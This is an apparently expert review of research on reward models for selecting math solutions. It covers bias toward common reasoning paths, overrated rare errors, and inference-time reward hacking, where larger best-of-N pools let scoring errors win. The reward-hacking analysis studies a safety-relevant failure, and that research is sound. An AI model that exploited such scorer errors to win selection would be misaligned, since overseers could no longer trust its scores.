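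From any state, the generator has up to $M$ familiar next steps, each with a probability on the order of $1/M$. It may also have unfamiliar next steps, each with a probability far below $1/M^2$. With $M = 10$, a familiar step comes up about one time in ten and an unfamiliar one much less than one time in a hundred. A path is *easy* if all its steps are familiar and *hard* otherwise. These terms describe how likely the generator is to write the path, not how difficult a person would find it.

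Bu and colleagues illustrate this with decimals. A generator asked whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 can take an easy path, comparing the digits from left to right, or a hard path, doing the arithmetic. Both give the right answer here. But only the hard path works when the question is whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0.

They therefore distinguish whether a path is valid from whether it is correct. A path is *valid* for a type of question if it is an acceptable way to solve questions of that type, and *correct* for a particular question if it solves it. Factoring is a valid way to solve quadratic equations, but it isn't correct for $x^2 + x + 1 = 0$, which can't be factored over the integers.

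The main assumption links correctness to frequency. Let $P(o)$ be the probability that the generator writes path $o$, which is the product of its step probabilities. The chance that a valid path is correct for a randomly chosen question is then

$$p_{\text{acc}}(o) = \frac{P(o)}{\sum_{o' \text{ valid}} P(o')}.$$

Bu and colleagues argue that a valid path the generator writes ten times as often as another solves ten times as many questions. They point out that researchers often measure a question's difficulty by its pass rate, or how often a model solves it, so hard questions are by definition those whose correct solutions are rare. They also suggest that pretraining would make a path's probability match how often it works.

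Their simulation gives concrete numbers. Its main task has four valid paths.

| Valid path | Generator's probability | Share of questions it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.3% | 72.8% |
| Hard, first | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| Hard, second | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| Hard, third | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The rest of the generator's probability goes to invalid paths, which solve nothing.

### Why an average favors the easy path

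In this model, the ORM's score for a path is the share of the task's questions that the path solves:

$$R_{\text{out}}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[o \text{ is correct}]\,\big].$$

Like a value label, the PRM's score for a state is the chance of eventually being right from there, averaged over the generator's continuations, but it is also averaged over the questions. By Proposition 4.2, an easy path gets a higher outcome score than any valid hard path, and where the two diverge, the easy path's next step gets a higher process score.

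For outcome reward models, the claim follows almost directly from the assumption. The more likely path solves more questions, so it has a higher average score. In the table, the easy path would score 0.73 and no hard path would score more than 0.13. For process reward models, the expected score is also higher after the familiar next state, because the generator is then more likely to finish on a path that solves a large share of the questions.

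Theorem 4.1 applies this to a question whose correct paths are all hard and branch off from an easy path at some point. The easy path is wrong for this question but still has the highest average score. Best-of-N with the ORM then returns a wrong solution whenever the easy path turns up in the pool, even if a correct hard path is there as well. The easy path has a probability of about $1/M^{L-1}$, so the chance of missing it in $N$ samples is

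$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M^{L-1}}\right)^N,$$

which goes to zero as N grows. Coverage still rises with N, but the chance of returning a correct hard path goes to zero.

The theorem gives the same result for two step-wise methods, in which the generator proposes N next steps and the PRM keeps the best one or the best few. These methods fail with far fewer samples because the generator only has to propose the familiar next step, which has a probability of about $1/M$. With $M = 10$ and $L = 4$, and ignoring constants, best-of-N reaches a 95% chance of failure at about 3,000 complete solutions, while the step-wise methods reach it at about 30 candidates per step.

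A scorer can fail on these questions and still choose well overall. If it doesn't know which question it faces, the easy path is its best choice. Based on the numbers in the table, one draw from the generator solves about 32% of the questions, while always taking the easy path solves 73%. Bu and colleagues also assume that the paths succeed or fail independently, which, as they acknowledge, leaves some questions with no correct path. Under that assumption, 20% of the questions have no correct path, and the theorem is about the other 7%, which only a hard path solves.

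### What the simulation found

The simulated chain has four layers with two states each. Bu and colleagues set N to 15 and tested on 200 questions for each of two tasks, with Task 1 as the target. These are the resulting shares of easy, hard and invalid paths.

| Method | Task 1: easy / hard / invalid | Task 2: easy / hard / invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no selection | 21.67 / 8.07 / 70.27% | 20.03 / 1.10 / 78.87% |
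| PRM best-of-N | 99.13 / 0.87 / 0% | 13.42 / 36.77 / 49.82% |
| ORM best-of-N | 21.00 / 7.30 / 71.70% | 20.23 / 0.97 / 78.80% |

The paper's "PRM best-of-N" chooses one step at a time, so it is a step-level search that keeps one candidate at each step. On Task 1, it made hard paths about nine times rarer, as the theorem predicts. The easy path gained 77 percentage points, but only 7 of these came from hard paths. The other 70 came from invalid paths, which are wrong for every question. Coverage, the chance that at least one of 30 outputs is correct, fell modestly, from 0.71 for the base model to 0.65 with PRM selection. The drop is close to the 7% of questions that need a hard path.

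The ORM row doesn't fit the theorem. The text says that both ORM and PRM selection over-favor easy paths, but the ORM's figures are within about 1.5 points of the base model's in every column. If a single draw is easy 21.67% of the time, a pool of 15 contains at least one easy path 97% of the time. Since the easy path has the highest average reward, ORM selection should have returned it about 97% of the time instead of 21%. The appendix notes that 70–72% of paths are invalid for the base model and the ORM methods, but doesn't explain why. The row looks like best-of-N with a score that doesn't distinguish between paths, which would make the returned path a random draw. The simulation therefore supports the claim only for step-wise PRM selection, not for best-of-N with an ORM.

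On Task 2, PRM selection raised the share of hard paths from 1% to 37% and lowered the share of easy ones. The total share of valid paths rose from 21% to 50%, although the paper's summary table lists PRM selection as failing to preserve other tasks. Task 2 has one easy path and three hard ones, and the valid outputs split 27 to 73 between easy and hard, close to an even choice among the four. The appendix counts PRM best-of-N among the "diversity-promoting" methods on this task, after describing it as strongly biased toward simple paths on Task 1. With only two tasks and opposite results, it would be a mistake to treat the 99% as typical.

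Bu and colleagues don't claim that their results apply directly to large models, and they list what they left out, including solutions of varying length, noisy rewards and reward hacking. Leaving out reward hacking is a serious gap for the question of whether selection favors common answers, because it means that a rare wrong solution can never get the top score in their setup.

### Rare methods that work more often

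The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that common paths solve more questions, and the paper's own example doesn't satisfy it. Arithmetic, the rare path, solves both decimal questions, so its average reward is 1. Comparing digits solves only one, so its average is 0.5. Similarly, the quadratic formula solves every quadratic equation that factoring solves and many that factoring doesn't, so it would have the higher average reward even if the generator seldom used it.

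The assumption fits specialized tricks, which are rare because few questions call for them, but not slow, general methods that the generator tends to skip for a shortcut. The proposition therefore covers only the first kind of rare reasoning.

### What value labels reward

Part of the argument holds for process rewards even without this assumption. A sound but unusual step gets a low value label if the generator usually goes wrong after it, so a search that ranks by value can drop it in favor of a familiar one.

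Estimating the labels from samples makes this worse for hard paths. If the generator succeeds only 2% of the time after a certain step, 16 sampled continuations will all fail about 72% of the time. The step then gets a label of 0, the same as a wrong step.

But a value label doesn't depend on how often the generator takes the step. If it writes a certain step once in a hundred tries and then succeeds nine times in ten, the label is 0.9. Value labels favor steps that the generator can finish from, and these aren't always the steps it writes most often. (Some process rewards measure a step's progress under a different model, which changes whose ability to finish counts.)

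The effect also disappears by the end of a solution. A finished correct solution has an exact value of 1, however rarely the generator writes it, because no steps remain that could go wrong. So we should expect value-based scores to favor easy paths much more in a search, which discards partial solutions, than in best-of-N over finished solutions. This argument doesn't apply to a PRM trained on correctness labels.

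### Scores for one question and scores for the average question

Averaging over questions is the least realistic part of the model, because a real reward model takes the question as input. On a question that only arithmetic can solve, an accurate ORM would score the digit comparison near 0 and the arithmetic near 1, so best-of-N would return the rare arithmetic path whenever the pool contained it.

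Real value labels are also specific to a question, because researchers compute them by continuing one solution to one problem. If every correct continuation takes a rare next step instead of the common one, the common step has a value of 0 for that problem and the rare step has a positive value. The exact labels therefore rank the rare step above the common one, which reverses the order given by the averaged labels.

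Training can still reintroduce averaging. A reward model fitted to 1-or-0 labels learns the average label over all inputs it can't distinguish. If the information it extracts from the question doesn't indicate which method will work, it scores each method by that method's average success rate, as in the theorem. So how far the theorem applies depends on how much of the relevant information in the question the reward model uses.

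A reward model can score a rare method higher where it is needed, even if the model uses only part of the information in the question. Suppose a common method solves three questions in four and the rest need a rare method. A reward model that can't distinguish the questions scores the common method 0.75 and the rare one 0.25. Now suppose it detects a cue, such as a sum on each side of a comparison, that appears in 90% of the questions needing the rare method and 10% of the others. Out of 100 questions, the cue appears on average in 22.5 that need the rare method and 7.5 that don't. When the cue is present, the model therefore scores the rare method 0.75 and the common one 0.25.

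If only one question in twenty needs the rare method, the same cue isn't enough to rank that method first. Out of 100 questions, the cue appears in 4.5 of the 5 that need the rare method and 9.5 of the 95 that don't, so the rare method scores 0.32 and the common one still scores higher. The ranking reverses only if the cue is more than 19 times as likely to appear in a question that needs the rare method as in one that doesn't. A reward model that uses the question imperfectly would therefore favor the right method on moderately unusual questions but the common method on the most unusual ones.

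### What happens when the question is missing

Bu and colleagues rely on *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) for evidence about real reward models. That study changed parts of the reward models' input and measured how the scores changed. It tested four openly available models: two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It used five sets of math problems, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad problems.

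To measure changes in the scores themselves, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question from a small Qwen math model, scored them with the smaller Skywork PRM before and after altering the input, and took the absolute difference. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Swapping in a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Cuts to the solution also had large effects. Deleting the second half of the steps often changed scores more than deleting the first half, and deleting every step except the final answer changed them most of all.

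A solution's score can change without affecting which solution is selected, so the paper also reports best-of-N results with the altered inputs. The table gives the average accuracy over four of the problem sets. The Skywork PRM is the 1.5-billion-parameter version and selects among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The Llama reward models select among 8 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

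| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM | Llama ORM | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, generator alone | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

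Xu and colleagues describe the loss from deleting the question as minor. For the Skywork PRMs, it was 0.4 points with the smaller one and 0.2 with the larger, but selection had gained only about 2 and 3 points respectively, so there was little to lose. On MATH500, the smaller PRM did better without the question, 86.0% against 85.4%, a difference of three problems. The Llama ORM is more informative because selection helps its generator much more. Without the question, its average fell by 3 points, and its GSM8K score fell from 74.7% to 68.6%.

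Without the question in their input, the four reward models kept about 71% to 93% of the gain from selection. This large share supports the worry that these models rely largely on the solution text.

The wrong-question row, by contrast, suggests that the scores depend on the question, since swapping it would otherwise have made no difference. With the Llama models, a mismatched question lowered accuracy to slightly below the generator's own. The larger Skywork PRM dropped to about the generator's level, though the smaller one kept roughly half of its gain. The scores also changed with the altered numbers, as a good verifier's should, because a solution that was right for 16 rolls per tray is wrong for 23.

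Deleting the question may do little harm because solutions repeat most of it. A solution to the baker's problem that begins "5 trays of 16 rolls make 80" has restated the first half of the problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check for consistency, and their results support this if consistency includes agreement between the solution and the question. This qualification is important for the theorem of Bu and colleagues, because a score averaged over all questions of a type wouldn't change with the numbers in a particular question, whereas the reward models' scores change a lot.

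However, detecting that the numbers don't match is easier than detecting that a question requires an unusual method, and none of the alterations tests the second skill. A test could use questions on which the common method fails and compare the scores of solutions that use that method with the scores of solutions that don't.

### Does consistent mean common?

Bu and colleagues infer from Xu's finding that scorers which reward consistency will favor common patterns of reasoning. This doesn't follow, because a solution can be consistent whether or not the generator often produces solutions like it. Xu and colleagues also never measured how often an answer or a method appeared in the samples.

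In the baker's problem, the common wrong solution has 80 baked, 40 sold in the morning, 20 sold in the afternoon, and 20 left. The rarer wrong solution has 80 baked, 20 sold, and 60 left. Read without the question, both are internally consistent, and so is the correct solution. A scorer that judged only internal consistency would not favor any of the three. Best-of-N would then return each about as often as the generator writes it, so selection wouldn't increase the common wrong answer's share.

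Consistency and frequency could still be correlated. A generator may make fewer slips and leave fewer gaps in familiar arguments than in unfamiliar ones, and a scorer sensitive to those flaws would then rank familiar arguments higher. A reward model trained on the generator's own samples also gets many more examples of the generator's usual methods than of unusual ones, so it may score the unusual ones less accurately, either too low or too high.

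Correctness also confounds the comparison, because common answers are right more often than rare ones on most problem sets, which is why majority voting works. Even a perfect verifier would therefore give common answers higher scores on average, without being biased toward them. A fair test would hold correctness fixed. For each question, it would compare the scores of common and rare wrong answers, and the scores of correct solutions that use common and rare methods. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

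Xu's cuts provide weak evidence that reward models don't mainly recognize which final answers are common for a kind of question. If they did, the question and final answer together should be enough to get close to the original score, but keeping only those two changed the scores more than any other cut. The evidence is weak because a bare answer looks very different from the full solutions that reward models usually score.

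Yue and Qu's geometry experiment is closer to a real test. When only one solution was correct, their ORM picked it more than twice as often as chance. A score based only on how often an answer appeared would have picked it no more often than chance, and usually less.

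## When does the highest score go to a rare wrong answer?

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that reward models overrate rare answers. For each question, Li and colleagues took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how often its answer occurred among all the samples. For most questions, that answer was rare. They concluded that reward models struggle with unusual errors, and that drawing more samples, or more varied ones, makes this worse. The simplified model of Bu and colleagues does not include this failure.

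Li and colleagues first compared two ORMs and two PRMs on solutions from four open generators with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each generator wrote ten solutions to every problem in MATH-500. For most generators, best-of-N beat a majority vote by less than 5%. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than the vote with all four reward models. Coverage was much higher throughout, so the ten solutions often included a correct one that the reward models failed to pick. For later tests, they kept the best ORM and the best PRM, both from Skywork, and two generators, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

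### Easy questions and hard questions

Li and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels, from level 1, where nine or ten of ten samples were right, to level 5, where at most one was. With 32 samples per problem, best-of-N did worse than the majority vote on easy levels and better on hard ones. A tree search that returned its highest-scored path did the same. Their exact figures for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 are for 128 samples.

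| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, ORM | Best-of-128, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Much of this pattern follows from how the levels are defined. A problem counts as easy if the right answer is common among the samples, which is also when a majority vote succeeds, so on level 1 another rule can easily do worse than the vote but hardly any better. On level 5 the vote is almost certain to be wrong. Any rule that ignores frequency and makes occasional mistakes would therefore look worse than the vote on level 1 and better on level 5.

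The pattern isn't purely an artifact, though. When Li and colleagues sorted the problems by the difficulty ratings that come with the MATH dataset, the vote scored 93% on the easiest level, the ORM 86% and the PRM 79%. On the hardest level the scores were 37%, 38% and 46%. (These ratings still correlate with how often a generator is right, so they don't remove the problem entirely.)

On level 1 problems, the PRM's best-of-128 selection was right 88.3% of the time. At least nine in ten of the original samples for these problems were right, so a solution picked at random would have been right about 90% of the time or more. Picking the highest-scoring sample did no better than that, and probably did worse. Wrong answers together make up roughly a tenth or less of the samples for each of these problems, so whenever best-of-128 failed, the top score had gone to an uncommon answer.

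Results from this PRM on this problem set are too little evidence for a general conclusion. On GSM8K, the same PRM scored 98.3% on level 1, against 99.7% for the vote, and it beat the vote on every other level. The ORM showed no weakness on level 1 of MATH-500. Accuracy also varied widely between runs. In five repeats with this generator and PRM, best-of-N scored between 61% and 70% on MATH. That 9-point range is about the size of the PRM's total loss to the vote on levels 1 and 2, which is 8 points over the 500 problems.

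### How a few overrated solutions take over

A reward model can cause this pattern with very few errors, as long as they are large ones. Take again the problem on which 10% of samples are right, 60% give one common wrong answer and 30% give scattered wrong answers. Suppose the reward model ranks right solutions above wrong ones, except that 1% of the wrong solutions get a spurious score above everything else. Each sample then has a 0.9% chance of being one of these overrated solutions, and the chance that a pool contains at least one is

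$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^N.$$

Best-of-N returns a right solution if the pool contains a right one and no overrated one. The probability of this is $0.991^N - 0.891^N$, the chance of drawing no overrated solution minus the chance of drawing neither an overrated solution nor a right one.

| N | Coverage | Pool contains an overrated solution | Best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
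| 4 | 34% | 3.6% | 33% |
| 16 | 81% | 13.5% | 71% |
| 24 | 92% | 19.5% | 74% |
| 64 | over 99% | 44% | 56% |
| 256 | over 99% | 90% | 10% |

Accuracy peaks at 24 samples. At 256 samples, it falls back to the accuracy of a single sample, even though the pool almost certainly contains about 25 correct solutions.

In this example, a right solution outscores a wrong one in 99% of pairs. The figure was only 90% for the reward model with Gaussian scores, yet best-of-N with that model was right 98% of the time at N = 1,000. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to best-of-N accuracy with a large pool. Best-of-N depends on which solutions get the very highest scores, and random pairs hardly ever include them.

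On an easy problem, where 90% of samples are right, the same reward model overrates only 0.1% of samples, but a pool of 128 still contains an overrated one 12% of the time. Best-of-128 is therefore right 88% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample, while a majority vote is almost always right. On the hard problem, best-of-128 is right 31% of the time, whereas the vote nearly always returns the common wrong answer. So best-of-N can be less accurate than majority voting on easy problems and more accurate on hard ones, even if the reward model overrates the same fraction of wrong solutions on both.

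These overrated solutions are rare, but they can still give common answers. If every wrong solution to the hard problem has the same 1% chance of a spurious score, two thirds of the overrated solutions give the common wrong answer, because 60 of the 90 wrong samples in every hundred give that answer. Rare answers would get most of the spurious scores only if the reward model overrated them more often. With rates of 2% for scattered wrong answers and 0.5% for the common one, 0.9% of all samples are still overrated, but two thirds of those have rare answers.

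A rare wrong answer can get the top score either because most of the wrong samples are scattered over many answers, as on an easy problem, or because the reward model is less reliable on unusual solutions. Li and colleagues argue for the second explanation.

### Counting rare answers without a baseline

Li and colleagues' main evidence is how often the answer of the top-scored wrong solution occurred in the pool. For most questions, it occurred fewer than five times, and with 128 samples, usually fewer than three. Frequent wrong answers rarely had the highest score. They call this an inverse long-tail phenomenon.

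The count does not account for how many wrong samples have rare answers. Suppose 64 of 128 samples are wrong, with one wrong answer occurring 24 times and the other 40 samples spread over answers that occur one to four times each. If scores were unrelated to frequency, each wrong sample would be equally likely to score highest among the wrong ones, so the top-scored wrong answer would be rare 62.5% of the time. Even with a reward model that has no bias against rare errors, the top-scored wrong answer would therefore be rare on most questions like this one.

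On easy questions, a wrong answer can be rare simply because there are few wrong samples. If a question has four or fewer wrong samples, no wrong answer can occur five times. At 97% accuracy, a pool of 128 samples contains about four wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, level 1 alone makes up a third of MATH-500.

The count also leaves out the right solutions. If a right solution scores higher than every wrong one, best-of-N still returns the right answer. A rare answer can therefore rank first among the wrong solutions without causing selection to fail.

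Even without a baseline, the result is some evidence against a strong version of the claim that reward models favor common reasoning. If frequent wrong answers reliably outscored rare ones, the highest-scoring wrong answer would be a frequent one in every pool that contained one. Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring wrong answer was seldom a frequent one, but how much this weakens the claim depends on how many of their pools contained a frequent wrong answer.

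They attribute the result to the training data. Reward models learn mostly from pairs of one right and one wrong solution, which cover only part of what a generator can write, and larger pools contain more solutions unlike anything in those pairs. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the overrated solutions with the training data. Even if the reward model were equally unreliable on all wrong solutions, larger pools would contain higher-scored errors because they contain more wrong solutions.

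The second piece of evidence, that best-of-N's answer switched from right to wrong more often than the vote's as the pool grew, is weak because best-of-N's choice changes more often in either direction. The newest of $N$ samples has a $1/N$ chance of having the highest score, whatever the mix of answers in the pool, while an answer with a clear lead in a vote rarely loses it. With Qwen2.5-3B and the ORM, accuracy was 64%, 67%, 66% and 63% at 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples. Since accuracy barely changed, about as many answers must have switched from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Even the final drop is uncertain, because the test by difficulty gave 67.8% for the same generator, reward model and pool size.

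### More variety at the same coverage

Adjusting the sampling temperature is a more direct way to change how varied the errors are. When Li and colleagues raised it, best-of-N's accuracy fell steadily with both generators. Coverage and the majority vote's accuracy dropped only at high temperatures (above 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B). Below those temperatures, the pools still contained right solutions for about as many problems, but the reward model picked them less often.

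To see what had changed, they measured the entropy of the wrong answers in 16 samples for each of 200 questions. Entropy is low if the wrong answers are mostly the same and high if they are spread evenly over many values. Entropy rose with temperature, as their explanation predicts.

But a higher temperature may also make more of the samples wrong. Suppose the share of right samples falls from 60% to 50% and the extra errors are scattered across many answers. Coverage and the majority vote would hardly change, but best-of-N would have more wrong solutions to choose from. Its accuracy could fall even if the reward model was equally good at detecting rare and common errors. The temperature test therefore supports the claim that varied sampling can hurt best-of-N, but it doesn't isolate rarity as the cause.

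### When more samples start to hurt

The theory of over-optimization is about an answer's score and doesn't consider how common the answer is. The usual experimental design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for true quality, and researchers train weaker "proxy" reward models on its preferences. As they select more strongly for the proxy score, the gold score typically rises at first and later falls.

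Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer selected by best-of-N ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of error in its score, and a larger pool offers more chances for a large error.

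As in the derivation of the KL bound, let $u$ be a solution's rank by score, with density $N u^{N-1}$ for best-of-N's choice. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward at that rank (for a math problem, the share of solutions that are right), the expected true reward is

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The *hacking threshold* is the value of $N$ beyond which $f(N)$ falls even though the proxy score keeps rising. At the threshold, the derivative of $f$ is zero:

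$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + N \ln u$ is negative at ranks below $e^{-1/N}$ and positive above it, so a slightly larger pool shifts probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. The threshold is the number of samples at which the true reward gained at the higher ranks offsets the reward lost at the lower ones. In the example with 1% of wrong solutions overrated, right solutions occupy ranks 0.891 to 0.991 and the overrated ones rank above them. The threshold is about 24 samples, where $e^{-1/N}$ is 0.959, within the range of the right solutions. With more samples, the right solutions lose probability to the overrated ones.

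Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves, depending on whether true reward rises or falls with rank at the two ends of the ranking.

| True reward as N grows | At the lowest ranks | At the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Improves throughout | rises | rises |
| Improves, then declines ("reward hacking") | rises | falls |
| Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") | falls | rises |
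| Declines throughout | falls | falls |

They call their main theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but it allows all four curves, including steady improvement. It states that $f$ has at most one turning point if a larger $N$ shifts the choice toward higher ranks in a regular way, as it does in best-of-N, and if the true reward is bounded and never negative.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose solutions are right at ranks 0 to 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.99, and wrong everywhere else. Best-of-N is then right with probability $0.5^N + 0.99^N - 0.9^N$, which is 59% at N = 1, 37% at N = 3, 71% at N = 25 and 13% at N = 200. Accuracy falls, rises and falls again, so there are two turning points. The proof seems to go wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $N$. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if $r(u)$ has no more than one peak or trough. The signs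 at the two ends are also only a rough guide. In the example with overrated solutions, $r(u)$ is flat at both ends, which would make it a steady curve under the table's classification, yet accuracy rises to 74% before it collapses.

If $r(u)$ isn't single-peaked, accuracy may fall at small $N$ and rise later, or rise first and then fall. A researcher choosing $N$ therefore can't rule out improvement at larger pools just because accuracy has fallen.

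Khalaf and colleagues tested the theory on 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the highest-scored responses, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. Even when only the top 5% of responses had this decline, selection tuned to avoid it gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50.

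A more realistic test used small proxy models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with either none or a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of the proxies produced the rise and fall. When a proxy disagreed with the gold score throughout, it was best not to select at all. These were chat responses, and the gold scores came from another reward model, so the results show that the curve occurs with trained reward models, but not where it would peak for math answers.

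### What a small average error allows

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the highest-scored solutions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage this can do. They measure the reward model's error over the generator's own samples, as the average squared difference between the learned score $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$:

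$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

$\varepsilon^2$ weights each solution's squared error by how often the generator writes that solution. Overrating an answer with a 60% share by half a point adds 0.15 to $\varepsilon^2$, while overrating a group of solutions with a combined share of 0.1% by a full point adds only 0.001. A small $\varepsilon^2$ therefore means the reward model is accurate on common solutions, but it can still be badly wrong on rare ones.

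Since best-of-N can make a solution up to $N$ times as likely, the average squared error on returned solutions is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of the error is at most the square root of that:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\,|\hat r - r^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set against this is the benefit of searching a larger pool. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with some better policy $\pi^*$ and call the difference in expected true reward the *regret*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, they show that it is at most

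$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

once the pool is large enough. $C$ measures how far the generator is from the better policy. It is the average, over solutions written by $\pi^*$, of how many times more often $\pi^*$ writes them than the generator does. If $\pi^*$ writes only the generator's right solutions, in the same proportions, and the generator is right 10% of the time, $C$ is 10.

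As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so there is a best pool size. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows in line with the second term. In these cases, the errors are on solutions that the generator rarely writes, which appear only when $N$ is fairly large. They note that in practice it may be impossible to know the $N$ at which performance starts to decline, especially for an individual prompt.

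Even with the best $N$, the regret of best-of-N can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants ignored, that is 0.046 against 0.01. The gap arises because $N$ has to do two jobs, finding good solutions and limiting the exposure to errors. (Their own method separates the two by penalizing large departures from the generator.)

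This disadvantage disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. The better policy, which writes only right solutions, raises the probability of each by the same factor, $1/p$, so no right solution is much harder to reach than the others. Under that condition, tuned best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate, but it can still fail if $N$ is too large.

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled pools from them. These are the changes in accuracy from using best-of-8,192 instead of the generator, Phi-3-Mini, alone.

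| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU math and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only the smallest reward model made the generator worse, and only its result on GSM8K is clearly outside the margin of error. On GSM8K, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell while the reward model's own score kept rising. The other three reward models still improved accuracy with over 8,000 samples, though some may have improved it more with fewer. If 1% of wrong solutions scored above all the right ones on every problem, best-of-8,192 would almost always be wrong. Errors that severe must therefore be absent on many of these problems, at least with the better reward models.

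### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal outside right-or-wrong tasks. Block also co-wrote the paper that reached that conclusion. They object to the use of expected reward and squared error. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which solution wins, and reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, which don't provide a true numerical reward to measure error against.

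They judge a method by its *win rate*, the chance that its output is truly better than a fresh sample from the generator, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, by how often it disagrees with the truth about two random samples. The regret in win rate is then at most, again leaving out constants,

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

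The second term is the share of the better policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the generator's, so it covers good solutions too rare for a pool of this size to find reliably. Sriraman and Block prove that no method using the same samples and scores can in general beat tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor.

The two papers disagree because win rate limits how much any one output can matter. Huang and colleagues' cases against best-of-N involve a few improbable outputs with very large effects on expected reward. An output a hundred times as good as a typical one can dominate an average, but in a comparison it counts as one win, just as a slightly better output does.

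The dispute has little bearing on math answers. If a single sample is right with probability $p$ and best-of-N with probability $a$, the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-p}{2}.$$

The win rate rises and falls with accuracy, so both are highest at the same $N$. In the example with overrated solutions, the win rate reaches 82% at 24 samples and falls back to 50% at 256. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N remains vulnerable to reward hacking when $N$ is large, and they propose a variant that picks at random from the top-scored fraction of the pool.

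Their guarantee can also become uninformative when solutions are simply right or wrong but the reward model gives graded scores. If 10% of samples are right, two random samples are both right or both wrong 82% of the time. Such a pair has equal true reward, so giving the two samples different scores counts as half an error. If the scores always differ, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is at least 0.41 even when the model ranks every right solution above every wrong one, and the bound guarantees nothing. Their result matches that of Huang and colleagues if the learned score also takes only two values.

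### Average scores and highest scores

Bu and colleagues' claim is about average scores, but the failures described here depend on the highest scores. A reward model can favor common reasoning on average and still give its highest score to a rare error.

Suppose a common wrong answer makes up 60% of the samples, and its scores are Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Rare wrong answers make up 30%, and their scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as if the reward model scored unfamiliar solutions less accurately. Here are the average highest scores in each group.

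| Pool | Common wrong answer | Rare wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples (6 common, 3 rare) | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 100 samples (60 common, 30 rare) | 1.66 | 2.04 |

With ten samples, the highest-scoring wrong solution usually gives the common wrong answer. With a hundred, it usually gives a rare one, even though solutions with the common answer still score higher on average and are still twice as numerous. Tests on small and large pools could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the reward model favors common answers.

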